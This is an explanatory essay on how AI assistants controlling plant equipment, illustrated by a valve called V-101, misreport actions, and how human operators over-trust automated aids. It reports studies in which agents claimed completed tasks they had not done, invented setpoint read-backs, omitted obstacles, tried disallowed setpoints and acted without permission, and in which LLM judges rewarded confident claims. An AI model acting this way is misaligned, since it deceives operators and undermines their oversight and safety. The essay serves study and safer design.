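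The paper's opening example is a gripper that has to pick up a workpiece. The generated program commands the gripper to close, waits for a fixed time and then commands the lift to rise. If the gripper takes longer than that to close, even within its normal range, the lift rises without the workpiece. Every command is correct and in the right order, but the program assumes that the gripper has closed once the fixed time has passed. A program for V-101 would make the same assumption if it waited 12 seconds and started the next operation without reading the switch.

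*PLCWorld* contains 100 simulated tasks in which programs move machinery or handle materials. Each task has several operating conditions, which differ in factors such as the starting state and device response time, for a total of 473 task-condition pairs. On every scan, the program's outputs change the simulated plant, and the plant's new state determines the next sensor readings. The evaluator determines success from the plant's state and the order of events, so a completion signal that the program sends too early does not count.

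Kim and colleagues define the "Execution Gap" to show how much an earlier check misses. Let A be the cases whose programs passed the check, F the cases in which the task failed, and W those with a safety violation. Then

Execution Gap = |A ∩ (F ∪ W)| / |A|

or in words, the share of accepted cases in which the program failed the task, broke a safety rule or did both. With OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 1,393 cases passed the check and 520 of them went wrong, a gap of 37 percent. The check is a modest one, covering whether the program has the required structure and uses its inputs and outputs as declared. But stricter checks also let many failures through. In one workflow, called AutoPLC, a compiler for industrial controllers accepted the programs behind 452 cases, and 179 of those still failed or violated a safety rule.

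GPT-5.5 succeeded in 83.96 percent of easy cases and 24.51 percent of hard ones. Easy tasks involve one basic function, while hard tasks require independent jobs to share equipment or space. Closing V-101 would resemble an easy task on its own, but would be closer to a hard one if another job were using the same tank, because the program would have to track conditions that the other job can change.

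Early announcements of completion appeared in only 2.7 percent of GPT-5.5's accepted cases that went wrong, compared with 21.9 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus. In 82.9 percent of those GPT-5.5 cases, the program had not established a valid completion by the deadline. (A case can have more than one of these labels.) Few programs failed only because they were slow. When Kim and colleagues doubled the time allowed, GPT-5.5's overall success rate rose only from 62.65 to 63.99 percent.

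One of the stalled programs came from Agents4PLC, a workflow in which a model also writes formal properties that the program must satisfy, and software checks the program against them. The task was to release a workpiece onto a receiver. Input X22 turns on when the receiver has the workpiece, but the program used it as a signal that the receiver was ready and waited for it before opening the gripper. The workpiece could not reach the receiver until the gripper opened, so the gripper stayed shut for the full 1,600 scans in all three operating conditions.

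The program had passed its checks because the generated properties contained the same misreading of X22. The checking software also had no model of the plant and allowed X22 to turn on at any time, so it could not detect that the program was waiting for something that would never happen.

The generated checks still have some value. Agents4PLC fully verified its programs for 11 tasks, and these succeeded in 37 of 40 cases with no safety violations. The program that misread X22 apparently accounts for all three failures. Where the verification ran out of time, programs succeeded in only 148 of 354 cases, though those tasks were different and may have been harder. Kim and colleagues present the X22 program as an example of one kind of failure and don't estimate how common that kind is. They also haven't compared their simulated plant with measurements from real equipment, so the success rates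 may not carry over to a factory.

The same kind of error could defeat a check on V-101. If the address list gives another valve's addresses for V-101's command and switch, the software will close that other valve, read its switch and wrongly confirm that V-101 has closed. The flow meter on V-101's feed line would still read 20, because V-101 would still be open.

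## How language-model assistants report actions that did not happen

A language-model assistant can tell an operator that valve V-101 is shut when it has sent no command and read no instrument. It can use the same words it would use after checking the position switch and the flow. The crew at Three Mile Island also reached a wrong conclusion, but they based it on an indicator light that had in fact gone out.

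*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) uses the term "false success" for cases where an assistant claims to have completed a task but the state of the system it was working on contradicts the claim. Advani studied customer service and personal apps, where the system is a database, but the definition applies equally well to a valve.

### Where a false report starts

An assistant can falsely report that V-101 is closed for at least four reasons, and each leaves a different trace in the runner's record of tool calls.

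| Origin of the false report | What happened at the plant | What the record of tool calls holds |
|---|---|---|
| The model sent no command | Nothing | No write to V-101 |
| The runner or controller refused the command, or the call failed | Nothing | A write followed by a refusal or an error |
| The controller accepted the command but the valve did not move | The motor, wiring or an interlock kept V-101 open | A write followed by a success code |
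| The model relied on an old reading | V-101 may have moved since the reading | No reading recent enough to support the claim |

Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, found cases in which an agent described a task as complete without making the tool calls that the task required. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea jointly ran the tests, which covered office tasks such as handling refunds and preparing for new employees.

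A failed step can disappear from an agent's final report. In one example, an agent had to email a new employee and attach the company handbook. It could not read the handbook file and wrote in its working notes that it would be unable to attach it. Two steps later, it sent an email saying the handbook was attached, even though its input already contained the information needed for an honest message. If a plant reading fails, the model may similarly invent a value.

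When the controller accepts a command but the valve does not move, a model that reports the movement may have made the same mistake a person might, treating a success code as proof that the valve moved. The remedy is to wait for the position switch and flow reading to confirm the movement before reporting it. A model that never sent the command needs a different kind of check.

Errors from old readings are easy to overlook because the readings were once true. Suppose the assistant read V-101's switch at 9:00, when the valve was closed, and a colleague opened the valve at noon. If the operator asks at 13:00 whether the valve is closed, a model that relies on the earlier reading in the conversation instead of calling the tool again will wrongly say yes.

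Comparing the assistant's reply with the record of tool calls can reveal that a command was never sent or that the controller refused it. If the command was sent and accepted but the valve has seized, the comparison will not reveal the failure, because the record shows a successful write.

### Why a model can write a report with no reading behind it

A language model writes by prediction. It takes all the text in its input, the context, and assigns a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the context and repeats the calculation. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

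P(reply | context) = P(w₁ | context) × P(w₂ | context, w₁) × P(w₃ | context, w₁, w₂) × …

where w₁, w₂ and so on are the successive words. A reading from V-101's switch can influence the reply only by being in the context. If it is there, a capable model will usually favour words that agree with it. If it is absent, the calculation goes ahead anyway, using the operator's request, the description of the plant and whatever the conversation already contains.

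Language models learn from enormous amounts of text in which a request, such as one to close a valve, is followed by confirmation that it was done. The confirmation is therefore probably a likely continuation even when no tool has returned anything. Similarly, if the operator asks for a setpoint of 18.5 °C, the obvious continuation is "read back 18.5 °C". An invented read-back therefore tends to look right, and an operator cannot detect it by checking whether the figure is plausible.

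The model also produces its tool calls by prediction, and models differ a lot in how often they make them. In one part of *Narrow and Deep*, four models answered questions about a plant's recorded data and could use query tools to look up facts about the equipment. GLM-5.2 used the tools in all 27 of its trials, while EXAONE-4.5-33B used them in 2 of 27.

A false statement then becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Baek and colleagues documented this in an agent that was booking a flight. The agent clicked the "Pay" button on a web page, and the browser tool's response included an instruction to take a snapshot to see what had changed. The agent waited instead, then wrote that it could see a message confirming the payment. The next snapshot still showed the payment form. The agent clicked something else, again took no snapshot, and wrote that it could see the reservation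 details. It then created two real calendar entries with a reservation number and the status "confirmed", and told the user that the booking was finished.

A plant procedure has the same structure, with more at stake. If closing V-101 is the step before someone opens a drain on the feed line, an assistant that has falsely reported V-101 closed may rely on that report and move on to the drain step.

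Baek and colleagues reviewed a tenth of their runs by hand and then searched others for similar behaviour, so their cases show how a false report develops but not how often one occurs. They do not name the models.

### Fourteen runs on a working air-handling plant

Younghwan Joo and Sung-il Kim of the Korea Institute of Energy Research in Daejeon ran the closest thing to a test of the V-101 conversation on real equipment. They let language models change setpoints on a plant that supplies very dry air to a test chamber. A slowly turning wheel of drying material removes moisture from the air until its frost point is near −40 °C. Most of the dried air then passes a cooling coil, heaters and a humidifier on its way to the chamber. A PLC controls the machines, which are commercial products, and several research groups use the plant every day.

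*Narrow and Deep* is mainly about what a model needs to know about a plant. It ends with live runs on two tasks.

In the dew-point task, the model had to make the air leaving the chamber slightly moister. The air's dew point, the temperature at which moisture starts to condense, began below −24 °C and had to rise to between −24 and −21 °C. The model could change only the air handler's humidity setpoint, between 3 and 7 percent.

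In the temperature task, the model had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, and any rise of 0.3 to 0.9 °C above the starting average counted as success. The model could change only the supply air temperature, between 15 and 21 °C. The chamber warms by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C for each degree added to the supply air, and roughly two thirds of that change occurs within one time constant, about three hours.

The runner gave the model its goal and prompted it every ten minutes to continue. It did not specify which setpoint the run allowed or what the limits were. A run ended when the model declared the task complete, time ran out, five of the model's commands in a row were refused, or one of the plant's own safety rules stopped the run. The runner then restored the original setpoint.

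Every command went through what Joo and Kim call an invariant safety layer, a piece of ordinary software that was the same in all runs. It checked, in this order:

1. whether the run allowed that setpoint;
2. whether the value lay in the permitted range;
3. whether a person had recently written to the plant;
4. whether the change respected absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes.

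If the command passed, the software wrote the value to the plant, read it back and recorded the result. It recorded refusals too. The read-back confirmed that the control system had stored the new setpoint. The dew-point sensor and the chamber's thermometer then showed whether the air had responded.

GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model with about 750 billion parameters, did both tasks. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol did only the dew-point task. The models brought the air into the target band in all eight dew-point runs, taking 15 to 21 minutes from the first accepted command. They did so in four of the six temperature runs, taking 57 to 65 minutes.

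So the models could usually do the job. They also tried a good many things they were not allowed to do. Of the 61 commands that reached the safety layer, it refused 25:

| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| The run did not allow that setpoint | 15 |
| The change exceeded the cumulative limit | 9 |
| The change exceeded the maximum step | 1 |

Eleven of the 15 disallowed commands were for the chilled-water setpoint. These attempts were understandable, because the plant's documentation advises adjusting that setpoint together with the supply air. The models also had to discover the rules by breaking them, so the 41 percent refusal rate probably reflects the design of the test more than how often an informed assistant would overstep. In one dew-point run, the mistake caused little delay. The model tried the drying wheel's setpoint, was refused, and ten seconds later raised the humidity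 setpoint, which was the right one.

The models were worse at reporting their actions than at controlling the process. In at least four of the 14 runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, GLM-5.2 issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes. During that time it described five setpoint changes in its messages and gave read-back values for four of them, although there were no new setpoints to read back.

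An operator following that conversation would have seen a steady series of adjustments, most of them apparently verified. The temperature would have given little early warning, since even the successful runs took about an hour to reach the band. The model twice obtained the actual setpoint, which had not changed, but its text attributed the difference to the plant. An operator who accepted that explanation would have looked for a fault in a controller that was working properly.

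This was probably one of the two runs that missed the target, since Joo and Kim say one of those went three hours without a command. They do not count either run as evidence that the target could not be met.

### How Joo and Kim measured unsupported claims

Invented setpoint changes were the most serious errors, but the models also made many smaller unsupported claims. Two judges checked the model's factual claims in each turn against the evidence available in that turn, which was the runner's message and the output of any tools the model had called. In each run, between 24 and 68 percent of GLM-5.2's claims lacked support, compared with 4 to 19 percent of gpt-5.6-sol's.

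The difference arose because gpt-5.6-sol read the plant in every turn, while many of GLM-5.2's unsupported statements came in turns where it called no tool. Joo and Kim changed the runner for two of GLM-5.2's dew-point runs so that it put the current readings into each message and asked again when the model answered without a tool call. In those runs, 31 to 38 percent of the model's claims were unsupported, compared with 47 to 59 percent in comparable runs without the change. The altered runs were also shorter, which may account for some of the improvement.

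"Unsupported" covers more than false statements. The judges looked only at the current turn, so a correct statement based on a reading from ten minutes earlier would count against the model. That seems harsh for a chamber temperature that changes slowly, but it is reasonable for a valve that someone else may have moved since.

The judges were two language models, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-opus-5-5, and gpt-5.6-sol was scoring its own runs. Their scores for whole runs had a correlation of 0.98. They agreed less well on individual turns, with a kappa of 0.69, just under the 0.70 threshold that Joo and Kim had set. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) Close agreement makes it unlikely that gpt-5.6-sol simply favoured its own runs, though both judges could make the same mistakes. Joo and Kim also settled the scoring rule while the runs were under way.

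The two models were not tested under equal conditions either. Only GLM-5.2 did the long temperature task, which gave it hours of turns to drift. The ranges are good evidence that an assistant's reports can be badly unreliable on real equipment, but weaker evidence for choosing between the two models.

The rate is very uncertain because it comes from only 14 runs on one plant. Four in 14 is 29 percent, and if the runs were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval would be about 8 to 58 percent. But there is no doubt that the changes were invented, because the safety layer kept its own record of every command. Joo and Kim conclude that this log should be the record of what was done, rather than the model's account.

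### How often agents claim success when they fail

Larger samples exist only for simulated systems. Advani analysed 9,876 conversations from tau2-bench, a public test in which an agent handles requests from airline, shop or telecom customers played by another language model. The agent's tools change a simulated system, and a program compares the system's final state with the one the task required. The agents used models from eight families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

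The agents failed in 1,730 conversations. Advani sorted these by searching the agent's last message for phrases that claim completion, such as "successfully" or "your refund has been processed", and phrases that admit failure or hand the user over, such as "I cannot" or "transferring you to a human". Conversations with only phrases of the first kind counted as false successes (616), those with only phrases of the second kind as honest failures (753), and those with both or neither as ambiguous (361).

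The percentages Advani reports are shares of failed conversations. The last column below converts them to shares of all conversations.

| Domain | Conversations | Failures | False success among failures | False success among all conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | about 10% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | about 10% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | about 0.4% |
| All | 9,876 | 1,730 | 36% | about 6% |

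An operator who reads "done" needs to know how likely that message is to be false. Advani does not give this figure, but the counts allow an estimate. The airline and retail agents succeeded 4,538 times and produced about 600 false successes. If every success ended with a completion message, roughly 12 percent of the completion messages were false. The share would be higher if some successes ended without such a message, as when the agent correctly refused a request.

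Searching for phrases is a crude method, but it worked reasonably well. A human check of 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them. A subtler problem is that the program scores the whole task, while the phrases concern only what the agent said. An agent that issued a refund and said so, but did not change the delivery address, could be counted as a false success. Similarly, a plant assistant might close V-101 as it said but leave the feed pump running against the closed valve. That failure is worth catching, even though the report about the valve would be true.

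Models differed widely. False success made up 13 percent of GPT-5.2's failures and 79 percent of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's. The latter is trained to reason at length before answering, but in Advani's reading of the transcripts, its reasoning tended to explain why the action should have worked without checking whether it had. Because these figures are also shares of failures, a model with a high share could mislead fewer people than one with a low share if it fails less often.

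The telecom result is the most relevant to plant design. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent could change the system, but in telecom the simulated customer could also change it and check whether a fix had worked. A plant has the same arrangement when a field operator is standing beside V-101 and can tell the assistant that it is still open.

Advani rightly does not claim that the second party caused the drop, since only one domain had a second party and it had just 15 false successes. Vocabulary might also explain the drop. The phrase list is mostly about refunds, bookings and cancellations, and a telecom agent might write "your data is working again", which is not on the list. A message with no listed phrase would be counted in the ambiguous group, which held 18 percent of the telecom failures. Even if all of those were false successes, the telecom share would be 21 percent,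 still less than half the airline figure. So wording probably doesn't explain the whole gap, although troubleshooting a phone differs from booking a flight in many other ways.

Advani found the same behaviour in AppWorld, a test in which agents write programs to operate simulated personal apps. When agents failed a task and recorded an explicit verdict on their own work, the verdict was "success" 75.8 percent of the time. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder, which are now several generations old, so the figure is historical. The method is still useful because the agents wrote their verdict into a database field, and nobody had to interpret their phrasing. Two of the four agent designs recorded "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. Advani excluded them because a status that never changes carries no information. A control-screen assistant that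 can only display "done" would have the same defect.

### Why a second language model often misses the mistake

Advani tested a safeguard in which another language model reads the conversation and decides whether the agent succeeded. Five such judges, each tried with five different prompts, did little better than guessing.

Advani measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the judge gives a randomly chosen false success a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen true success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1. The best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed. The same judge scored 0.576 with the last message included, and 0.632 when given the full task specification, including the list of expected actions.

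The judges were responding to confident language. Advani found that they scored messages asserting completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher than messages admitting failure, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 1 meant "completed", regardless of what had happened. They did worse than chance at separating false successes from honest failures, because they rated agents that admitted failing below agents that falsely claimed success. A developer who used judges like these to score a model during training would be rewarding it for claiming success.

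A much simpler program, which counts words and word pairs and learns which ones go with false success, did better. It scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. In a separate comparison, a reviewer who read the 10 percent of conversations it flagged as most suspicious would have found 72 percent of the false successes, compared with 13 percent using the best judge. Half of the program's flags would have been false alarms. The program also depends on local vocabulary, and its score fell to about 0.67 when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. A plant would need its own collection of labelled failures, and few plants have logged enough of them. The program also reads only text, so it could not detect a seized valve.

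Language models can sometimes check one another. The judge that Baek and colleagues used caught the missing handbook by comparing the email's text with the tool call that sent it. It had a separate yes-or-no question for each requirement of the task. Advani's judges had to give one overall verdict, even when the prompt contained a checklist, and they were also older models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. "Does any tool output show V-101 shut?" is an easier and more useful question than "Did the assistant succeed?", and for a valve an ordinary program can answer it without a language model.

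### What current models do

Advani's agents date from late 2025 and early 2026. Wang, Wang and Wu (2026), in *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, tested newer ones, including gpt-6-astra, claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash, on tau2-bench's telecom tasks. They required the agent to end each message to the customer with a tag for its stage: still gathering information, ready to act, something changed but not finished, or completed. They determined the correct tag by replaying the conversation and inspecting the state of the simulated system.

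Several models did badly at tagging the stage of a task while it was under way. gpt-5.5 and the older gpt-4.1 were right at least 87 percent of the time before acting and after finishing, but only 6 to 12 percent of the time in between. Most wrong tags named a stage the task had already passed. Among the five models whose weakest point was mid-task, 10 to 18 percent of the wrong tags marked the task as complete too early.

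The newest models reversed the pattern. gpt-6-astra was right at every mid-task point, once Wang and colleagues had allowed for the extra formatting around its replies. After the work was finished, it was right only 48 percent of the time. When gpt-6-astra, claude-opus-5 and gemini-3.8-flash were wrong about finished work, they always placed the task at an earlier stage than it had reached. Some of these errors may reflect sensible caution, because the models marked a task as complete more often after the customer had said the problem was solved.

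For V-101, that would mean reporting "still closing" when the valve is already shut. This is the safer error, but an operator who hears it may send the command again or call someone out to look at a working valve. After enough false reports, the operator will start to discount the message.

The caution is also easily lost. In a separate experiment with nine models and scripted tasks, Wang and colleagues removed a tool that the model needed for the next step and assigned that step to another system. False claims of completion rose from 6.2 to 64.4 percent, even though the task was just as unfinished as before. Because the researchers made both changes together, it is unclear which mattered more.

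Plants divide work this way all the time. To isolate a tank, an assistant might close V-101 while a field operator shuts a hand valve that software cannot operate. If the assistant treats its share as the whole job, it may report the tank isolated while the hand valve is still open. This is a guess based on scripted office tasks, such as moving meetings, and nobody seems to have tested it on a plant. When agents did the same kinds of task freely, without such a handover, they stopped too early and claimed to have finished in only 1.6 percent of runs.

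A false claim that a task is complete can also make an agent stop too early. Wang and colleagues found that in 13 of 17 widely used frameworks for building agents, the runner continues or stops depending on a signal from the model. In one telecom run, the model declared the task done and the runner stopped, although the customer's connection measured 27.5 megabits a second and had to reach 200. The equivalent on a plant would be a runner that stops polling V-101's switch because the model has said the valve is shut.

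OpenAI's own tests suggest that newer models still misreport their actions. In September the company cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model was less honest than its predecessor about which steps it had taken, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model sometimes went ahead without asking the user's permission. OpenAI had been trying to make its models more persistent on hard tasks, and Jain described a tension between persistence and keeping the models within their limits. Neither article reports how often either behavior occurred.

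The models OpenAI did release in November, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, have a milder form of the fault. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the company's finding that both "were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra, although they performed about as well on most other alignment tests.

An assistant can mislead an operator with a true statement that leaves out something important. "I sent the close command for V-101 at 14:02" may be true, but if the controller replied that an interlock had blocked the command because the feed pump was still running, the operator needs to know that too.

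## Experiments on operators who follow automated aids without checking

An assistant that wrongly reports V-101 closed may do little harm if the operator checks the position switch and the flow before relying on the report. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied how often people make such checks. In a typical experiment, volunteers run a simulated plant with help from an automated aid. The aid works perfectly for a while, then makes a mistake that the volunteers could detect by checking the plant's instruments.

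### Two terms and two kinds of error

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. It describes what people do before they know whether the automation is right, so an operator can be complacent for years without making an error. Rarely checking a reliable tool that could do no damage is a sensible way to save effort, so it doesn't count as complacency.

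Automation bias means using an automated cue in place of one's own search for evidence. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka introduced the idea in 1996. They described people treating a decision aid's output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, *Misuse of automation*, 2010).

Automation bias can cause omission errors, in which the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm, and commission errors, in which the operator acts on an automated statement that is wrong. For example, V-101 might close as ordered and drift open an hour later. The operator makes an omission error if the assistant does not mention the change and the operator does not look. The operator makes a commission error if the assistant wrongly says that V-101 is shut and the operator then tells a colleague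 to open a drain on the feed line.

Complacency can lead to either error. But an operator may also read every relevant instrument, see that the readings contradict the automation, and follow the automation anyway. This is automation bias even though the operator checked, so researchers need to know what people looked at as well as what they decided.

### How researchers count checks

Much of the evidence on process control comes from experiments that Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology ran on a simulator called AutoCAMS. It imitates a spacecraft's life-support system, which automatically keeps oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits until a valve blocks, leaks or sticks open, or a sensor fails. An alarm usually comes on, and the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair. Meanwhile, the participant has to divide their attention between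 this and two smaller tasks, recording a reading every minute and clicking on an icon that appears at random.

The automated aid proposes a diagnosis for each fault. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, flow rates and graphs. The simulator hides each one until the participant clicks on it, then shows it for ten seconds. The software logs every click, so the researchers know which readings a participant opened before ordering a repair.

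They also work out in advance which readings would show whether a diagnosis is right. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, needed two readings for the simplest faults and three or four for harder ones. The hardest took two readings and two test actions, because two different faults looked alike until the participant intervened. The score for each fault is then

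checking score = necessary steps completed / necessary steps

If the necessary readings were V-101's switch and flow meter, an operator who opened only the switch reading would score 0.5. A displayed reading counts toward the score whether or not the operator took it in.

### Missed alarms in training

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), tested whether people check an aid more after seeing it fail. They recruited 24 engineering students and analysed the results of 23, excluding one who had not followed the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. During training, one group saw the aid fail to raise an alarm for two of ten faults, while the other saw it detect and diagnose all ten correctly.

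The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly and missed the thirteenth. It detected the fourteenth but misdiagnosed it.

The participants who had experienced missed alarms in training watched the plant more closely while no alarm was on. They opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with 14 in the group that had only received the warning. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 18 percent of the first group failed to notice it before the plant reached a critical state, compared with 80 percent of the warned group. At the second miss, the figures were 18 and 22 percent. The warned group apparently began to check carefully enough only after the aid had failed once.

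The experience made no difference to how participants checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and 17 of the 23 participants (74 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis of the fourteenth fault. Most of them had just noticed that the aid had missed the thirteenth. Those who rejected the wrong diagnosis had opened 89 percent of the relevant readings during the first nine faults, compared with 49 percent among those who accepted it.

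In an earlier experiment, the Berlin group had instead shown some participants false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues, these participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but watched the plant no more closely between alarms. Only 21 percent of participants in the experiment followed a wrong diagnosis. People apparently lose confidence in the function that failed but not in the rest of the machine, which is sensible if the functions are independent. In a language-model assistant they may not be. An operator who has caught it inventing a flow reading might start checking its readings but still accept its reports that an action is done.

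### Eighteen correct diagnoses, then a wrong one

Manzey and colleagues studied whether it matters how much of the job the aid does. They divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. The first group had no aid, the second had one that gave only a diagnosis, and the third had one that also listed the actions to take. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions once the participant confirmed them, much as an assistant might close V-101 after the operator approves.

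The experimenters told participants that the aid was reliable but imperfect and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then gave 18 correct diagnoses in three 40-minute blocks, and its nineteenth diagnosis was wrong.

Eighteen of the 42 participants with an aid followed its wrong diagnosis. In the group without an aid, 13 of 14 diagnosed the same fault correctly, so the instruments gave enough information. The three aided groups had different amounts of automation, but the number of people who made the error (six, seven and five) did not differ significantly. With only 14 people in each group, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

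More automation did reduce checking when checking was laborious. Participants completed an average of 93.5 percent of the necessary steps, with 97.6 percent for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the hardest. For the hardest faults, participants whose aid carried out the repairs did less checking than the others. Most of them opened the readings but skipped the test actions.

The aids still helped. Participants without one got about 91 percent of first repairs right during those blocks, making roughly 1.6 mistakes each over 18 ordinary faults. The aided groups got close to 100 percent right until the nineteenth fault. Someone who accepted every diagnosis without checking any instruments would have made one mistake. Blind acceptance would therefore have produced fewer mistakes than careful unaided work, but whether it would be acceptable in a plant depends on the consequences of that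 one mistake.

### Readings opened but not taken in

Of the 18 people who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Even if all 24 people who avoided the error had also opened every reading, 11 of the 35 people who checked fully still followed the wrong diagnosis, so the failure rate among full checkers was at least 31 percent.

Manzey and colleagues compared how long participants spent on each reading. While the aid was right, the people who later missed its error spent as long as everyone else. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, those who caught the error slowed down over readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace.

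A second experiment examined this more closely with 88 students, who all used the aid that carried out repairs. The simulation stopped as soon as a participant accepted or rejected the critical diagnosis, and the experimenters then asked what the readings had shown. Eleven participants accepted the diagnosis, including five who had opened everything they needed to check it and six who had not.

Three of those five remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, which would have matched the aid's diagnosis, when it had actually been much lower. They seem to have fitted the evidence to what they already believed, as the crew at Three Mile Island did with the signs of an open valve. A fourth could not recall how two readings compared, although the log showed that he had opened both. The fifth remembered the contradictory readings correctly but had followed the aid anyway, and could not clearly explain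 why. Only four of the 77 who rejected the diagnosis had similar memory gaps.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning that the participants kept opening readings but stopped paying attention to them. The timing supports that explanation better than the memory test does, because people who have just accepted a diagnosis may misremember a reading so that it agrees with their decision, and five people are too few to be conclusive. In either case, opening the readings did not prevent the error. Similarly, a log entry showing that an operator opened V-101's flow trend at 14:03 is poor evidence that the operator noticed the flow was still 20 cubic metres an hour.

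The second experiment also tested the effect of an early failure by giving half the participants a wrong diagnosis for their first fault. At the end, two of these 44 followed the critical wrong diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail. In the groups that worked longest, trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover from the early failure, but checking stayed high. Participants who had seen the failure opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, and the others opened 92.0 percent. Stated trust is therefore an unreliable guide to whether people check an aid. Reichenbach and colleagues report on the same 88 participants, so their paper describes the same experiment and is not independent confirmation.

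| Experiment | People with an aid | Followed the wrong diagnosis | Of these, had opened every necessary reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms in training (2008) | 23 | 17 (74%) | About a fifth |
| Three amounts of automation (2012) | 42 | 18 (43%) | 11 |
| Early failure or none (2012) | 88 | 11 (13%) | 5 |

The rates vary widely, even though they all come from one laboratory and one family of simulators. In the last experiment, participants had an extra day of practice and half had seen the aid fail, which probably explains part of the drop in the rate. None of these percentages is a reliable estimate of the rate in a control room.

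### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared an aid that gives wrong advice with one that suddenly gives none. Participants ran a simulated process with a perfect aid for several trials. Then the aid disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another, while a control group had no aid at all.

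Wrong advice from the aid and loss of the aid both slowed diagnosis, made it less accurate and raised the workload. Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. When the aid disappeared, participants took longer but lost only a modest amount of accuracy, presumably because they knew they had to work out the answer themselves.

Wickens and colleagues attribute the damage from wrong advice to automation bias and the damage from missing advice to complacency. The Berlin group uses "complacency" more narrowly, to refer to the readings people leave unopened. If the result carries over to V-101, "I cannot tell whether V-101 has closed" would delay the operator somewhat, but a false "V-101 is closed" would be more likely to lead to a wrong decision.

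### Is attention the problem?

Raja Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a common explanation for these errors in a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. People have limited attention, and when several tasks compete for it, they give less to the automation. The review found complacency in both experts and novices when they had several tasks at once, and simple practice did not eliminate it. Automation bias also affected both groups, and it occurred in teams as well as individuals. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it.

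Manzey and colleagues add two feedback loops. Each time the automation is right, trust rises and people check a little less. If nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to check even less. A failure has a stronger effect in the opposite direction.

Much of this fits the experiments. Participants had competing tasks, and those who missed a contradiction spent no extra time on it. But there was little evidence of the first loop, under which longer experience of a reliable aid should have made the error more common. Of the participants with no early failure, six of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and only three of 22 did so after 20. In the experiment with three amounts of automation, participants opened fewer readings over time, but they stopped opening those that were useful but not necessary and kept opening the ones they needed. Manzey and colleagues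 point out that complacency in real work develops over months or years, so a session of a few hours may be too short to show it.

The claim that training cannot help looks too strong if "training" includes practice with an aid that fails. An early failure cut the error rate from 20 to 5 percent. Warnings were much less effective, since every participant who followed a wrong diagnosis had been warned.

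What people are worried about also affects how they distribute their attention. When the Berlin group had students use the simulator after more than 20 hours awake, the students checked more, although the group had expected that they might check less. Only one of 16 followed the first wrong diagnosis, compared with seven of 16 who met it in a daytime session. The tired participants' extra checking came with slower responses on the icon task. A sample of 16 students is a poor basis for planning night shifts, but the result weakens the explanation that missed checks simply reflect a shortage of mental capacity.

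### Norman's case for better feedback

Donald Norman, a cognitive scientist then at the University of California, San Diego, blamed the design of the equipment. In *The "Problem" of Automation* (1989), he argued that automation causes trouble when it works without keeping people informed.

One of his cases is an airliner that was losing fuel from one side. The autopilot compensated by turning the control wheel, so the plane stayed level and the pilots didn't notice the imbalance. They could have seen the turned wheel at any time, but saw it only after the second officer commented on a falling fuel gauge.

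Norman imagines one captain handing control to the autopilot and another handing it to a first officer who flies by hand. Both captains have stopped flying the plane, but the first officer would probably say something like "I seem to be correcting this more and more", whereas the autopilot would correct silently until it reached its limit. Norman thinks this running commentary is what keeps a crew informed.

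He supports the point with an accident that involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter plane crashed in Massachusetts after its captain became incapacitated, possibly from a heart attack. The captain did not answer the first officer's warnings, but he rarely answered anyway, so his silence did not seem unusual.

Norman writes that people who lack feedback "may not know if their requests have been received" or whether the machine is carrying them out properly, which describes the operator of V-101 well. He explains that designers leave feedback out because the automation works without it, so it seems optional until something fails.

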